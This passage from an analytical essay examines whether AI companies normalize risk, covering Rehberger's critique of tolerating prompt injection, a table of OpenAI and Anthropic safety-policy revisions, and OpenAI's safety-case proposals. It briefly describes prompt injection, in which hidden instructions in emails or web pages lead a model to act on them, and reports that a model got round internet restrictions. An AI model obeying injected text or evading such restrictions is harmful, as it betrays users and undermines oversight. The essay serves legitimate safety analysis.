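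Barkett and colleagues chose the three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

### Tolerating prompt injection

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model may follow them. Companies know about this risk and have no complete defence against it. Rehberger complains that more and more of them nevertheless let models take important actions based on such material, and that over time they relax or drop human supervision because "it worked last time".

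Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the essay and says he had worried for some time that people might not care about prompt injection, because no headline-grabbing case had shown it causing real economic harm.

The lack of a disaster is some evidence that the danger was limited. Many companies were using these systems by then, and if successful attacks had been common and expensive, some would probably have become public. But the lack of a disaster is much weaker evidence about how often attacks succeed when someone tries them. Suppose an agent has read 100,000 emails without trouble, but only 20 of them contained hostile instructions. Only those 20 tested its resistance, and if it resisted them all, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that an attack works is still about 14 percent. Future attacks may also be more effective than past ones, because an attacker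 can look for a system's weakest point and copy whatever worked elsewhere, whereas the cold weather before Challenger's launch was bad luck.

The Shuttle programme's definition of an accepted risk required the circumstances behind it to be unlikely to recur. Prompt injection does not meet this condition, because anyone who can send an email can attempt it. A company could still accept the risk on other grounds, for example because its agent can't make payments or read private files. Rehberger's criticism applies if the company later removes those limits only because nothing has gone wrong.

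Deviance is harder to identify at AI companies than it was at NASA, which had a written rule against debris. Barkett and colleagues point out that a new industry has no mature standard, so common practice becomes the standard. A company could therefore copy its competitors' unsafe habits without breaking any rule.

### Do policy revisions follow safety information or competitors?

Barkett and colleagues accept that they have no conclusive evidence of normalization. Researchers' resignations and repeated policy changes are consistent with it, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also acknowledge that AI failures are harder to measure than the erosion of an O-ring, that it is often unclear whether an odd answer is an anomaly, and that AI companies discuss their risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage.

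They propose a partial test. If companies are learning, they should revise their safety policies after new safety information, and their thresholds should become stricter or more carefully qualified. If normalization is occurring, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to rivals should become entrenched. The table applies this test to some dated revisions.

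| Date | Revision | Apparent reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework | Its own testing, expert advice and experience, according to OpenAI | Clearer requirements, but narrower scope and a provision about rivals |
| 2 May 2025 | OpenAI made behaviour problems a reason to block a release | The GPT-4o update | Stricter |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy | Competition, at least in part | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
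| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework | Californian and European rules | More documentation |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announced new safety measures | The July incident and the growing abilities of its models | Stricter |
| Mid-September 2026 | OpenAI began regular reports on misbehaviour by its models | Press reports about the wiki episode | Stricter |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI proposed safety cases for training | A model got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Stricter |

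Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its safety policy is the best evidence that competition influences which risks AI companies accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had made such a promise but weakened it, according to Semafor's report from that month, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop on their own, less careful ones will set the pace.

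A rival's progress does not affect whether Anthropic's own models are safe, so under the proposed test this change counts towards normalization. The same revision introduced Risk Reports, which fit learning better because they make it easier for outsiders to examine the company's reasoning.

The February revision, though, looks more like a deliberate trade-off between safety and competition than the normalization Vaughan describes. Anthropic openly changed its promise and gave a reason, while NASA's managers mostly failed to notice that their standard had weakened. The test cannot distinguish the two, because in both cases the revisions would follow competitive events.

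OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is harder to classify. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the changes to lessons learned, and the revision did strengthen the requirements for showing that safeguards work. But OpenAI also moved persuasion risks out of the framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Barkett and colleagues would expect normalization to entrench such provisions.

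The August measures fit learning better, because both explanations given for them involve new safety information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links them to the July incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI said they were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

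Two of the revisions fit neither prediction. The May framework mainly responded to the law. The September reports followed publicity about the wiki episode, which OpenAI already knew about.

The order of events is weak evidence of normalization because releases are so frequent. If rivals release something notable every two weeks on average, at random times, the chance of at least one release in the 30 days before a given revision is 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88 percent, even if releases have no influence on revisions. If normalization raised that chance to 95 percent, finding a release in that window for all seven revisions would multiply the odds of normalization by only about 1.7. The content of a revision is more informative. Anthropic's new condition explicitly mentions competitors, which is much better evidence than its date.

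In this small sample, OpenAI's revisions since the July incident seem to mostly reflect learning, while Anthropic's change to its promise to pause seems to be a response to competition. However, OpenAI introduced most of its stricter rules only after something had gone wrong. NASA also improved its procedures after accidents, so this pattern doesn't show that a company would respond to weaker warnings.

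### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubted that a safety case for AI could yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

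Safety cases usually concern systems that are about to enter service, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments about deployment. OpenAI proposes using them earlier, which makes sense because several recent incidents happened inside AI companies. But its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

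IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes who would be responsible for safety under OpenAI's proposed principles for training frontier AI. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run. The people in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

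The veto would give more weight to doubts than OpenAI gave them in the GPT-4o decision. The automatic pause works like an expiry date on an accepted risk. But the reviewers would all be OpenAI managers, with the same commercial reasons to continue. The safety case would also need regular updates, because training changes the model and an argument that was sound on the first day may not apply three weeks later.

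In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI said these requirements slowed its releases. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

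These are substantial changes to make in two months, but the announcement doesn't show whether the safety cases are any good. People worked for years on the Nimrod's safety case and still missed the danger. OpenAI also wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, which is weaker than requiring the group's signature.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed a similar rule for the whole industry that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. It cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour.

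OpenAI suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A model that gives every actual next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower score. In InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Better reasoning could therefore make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

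OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.
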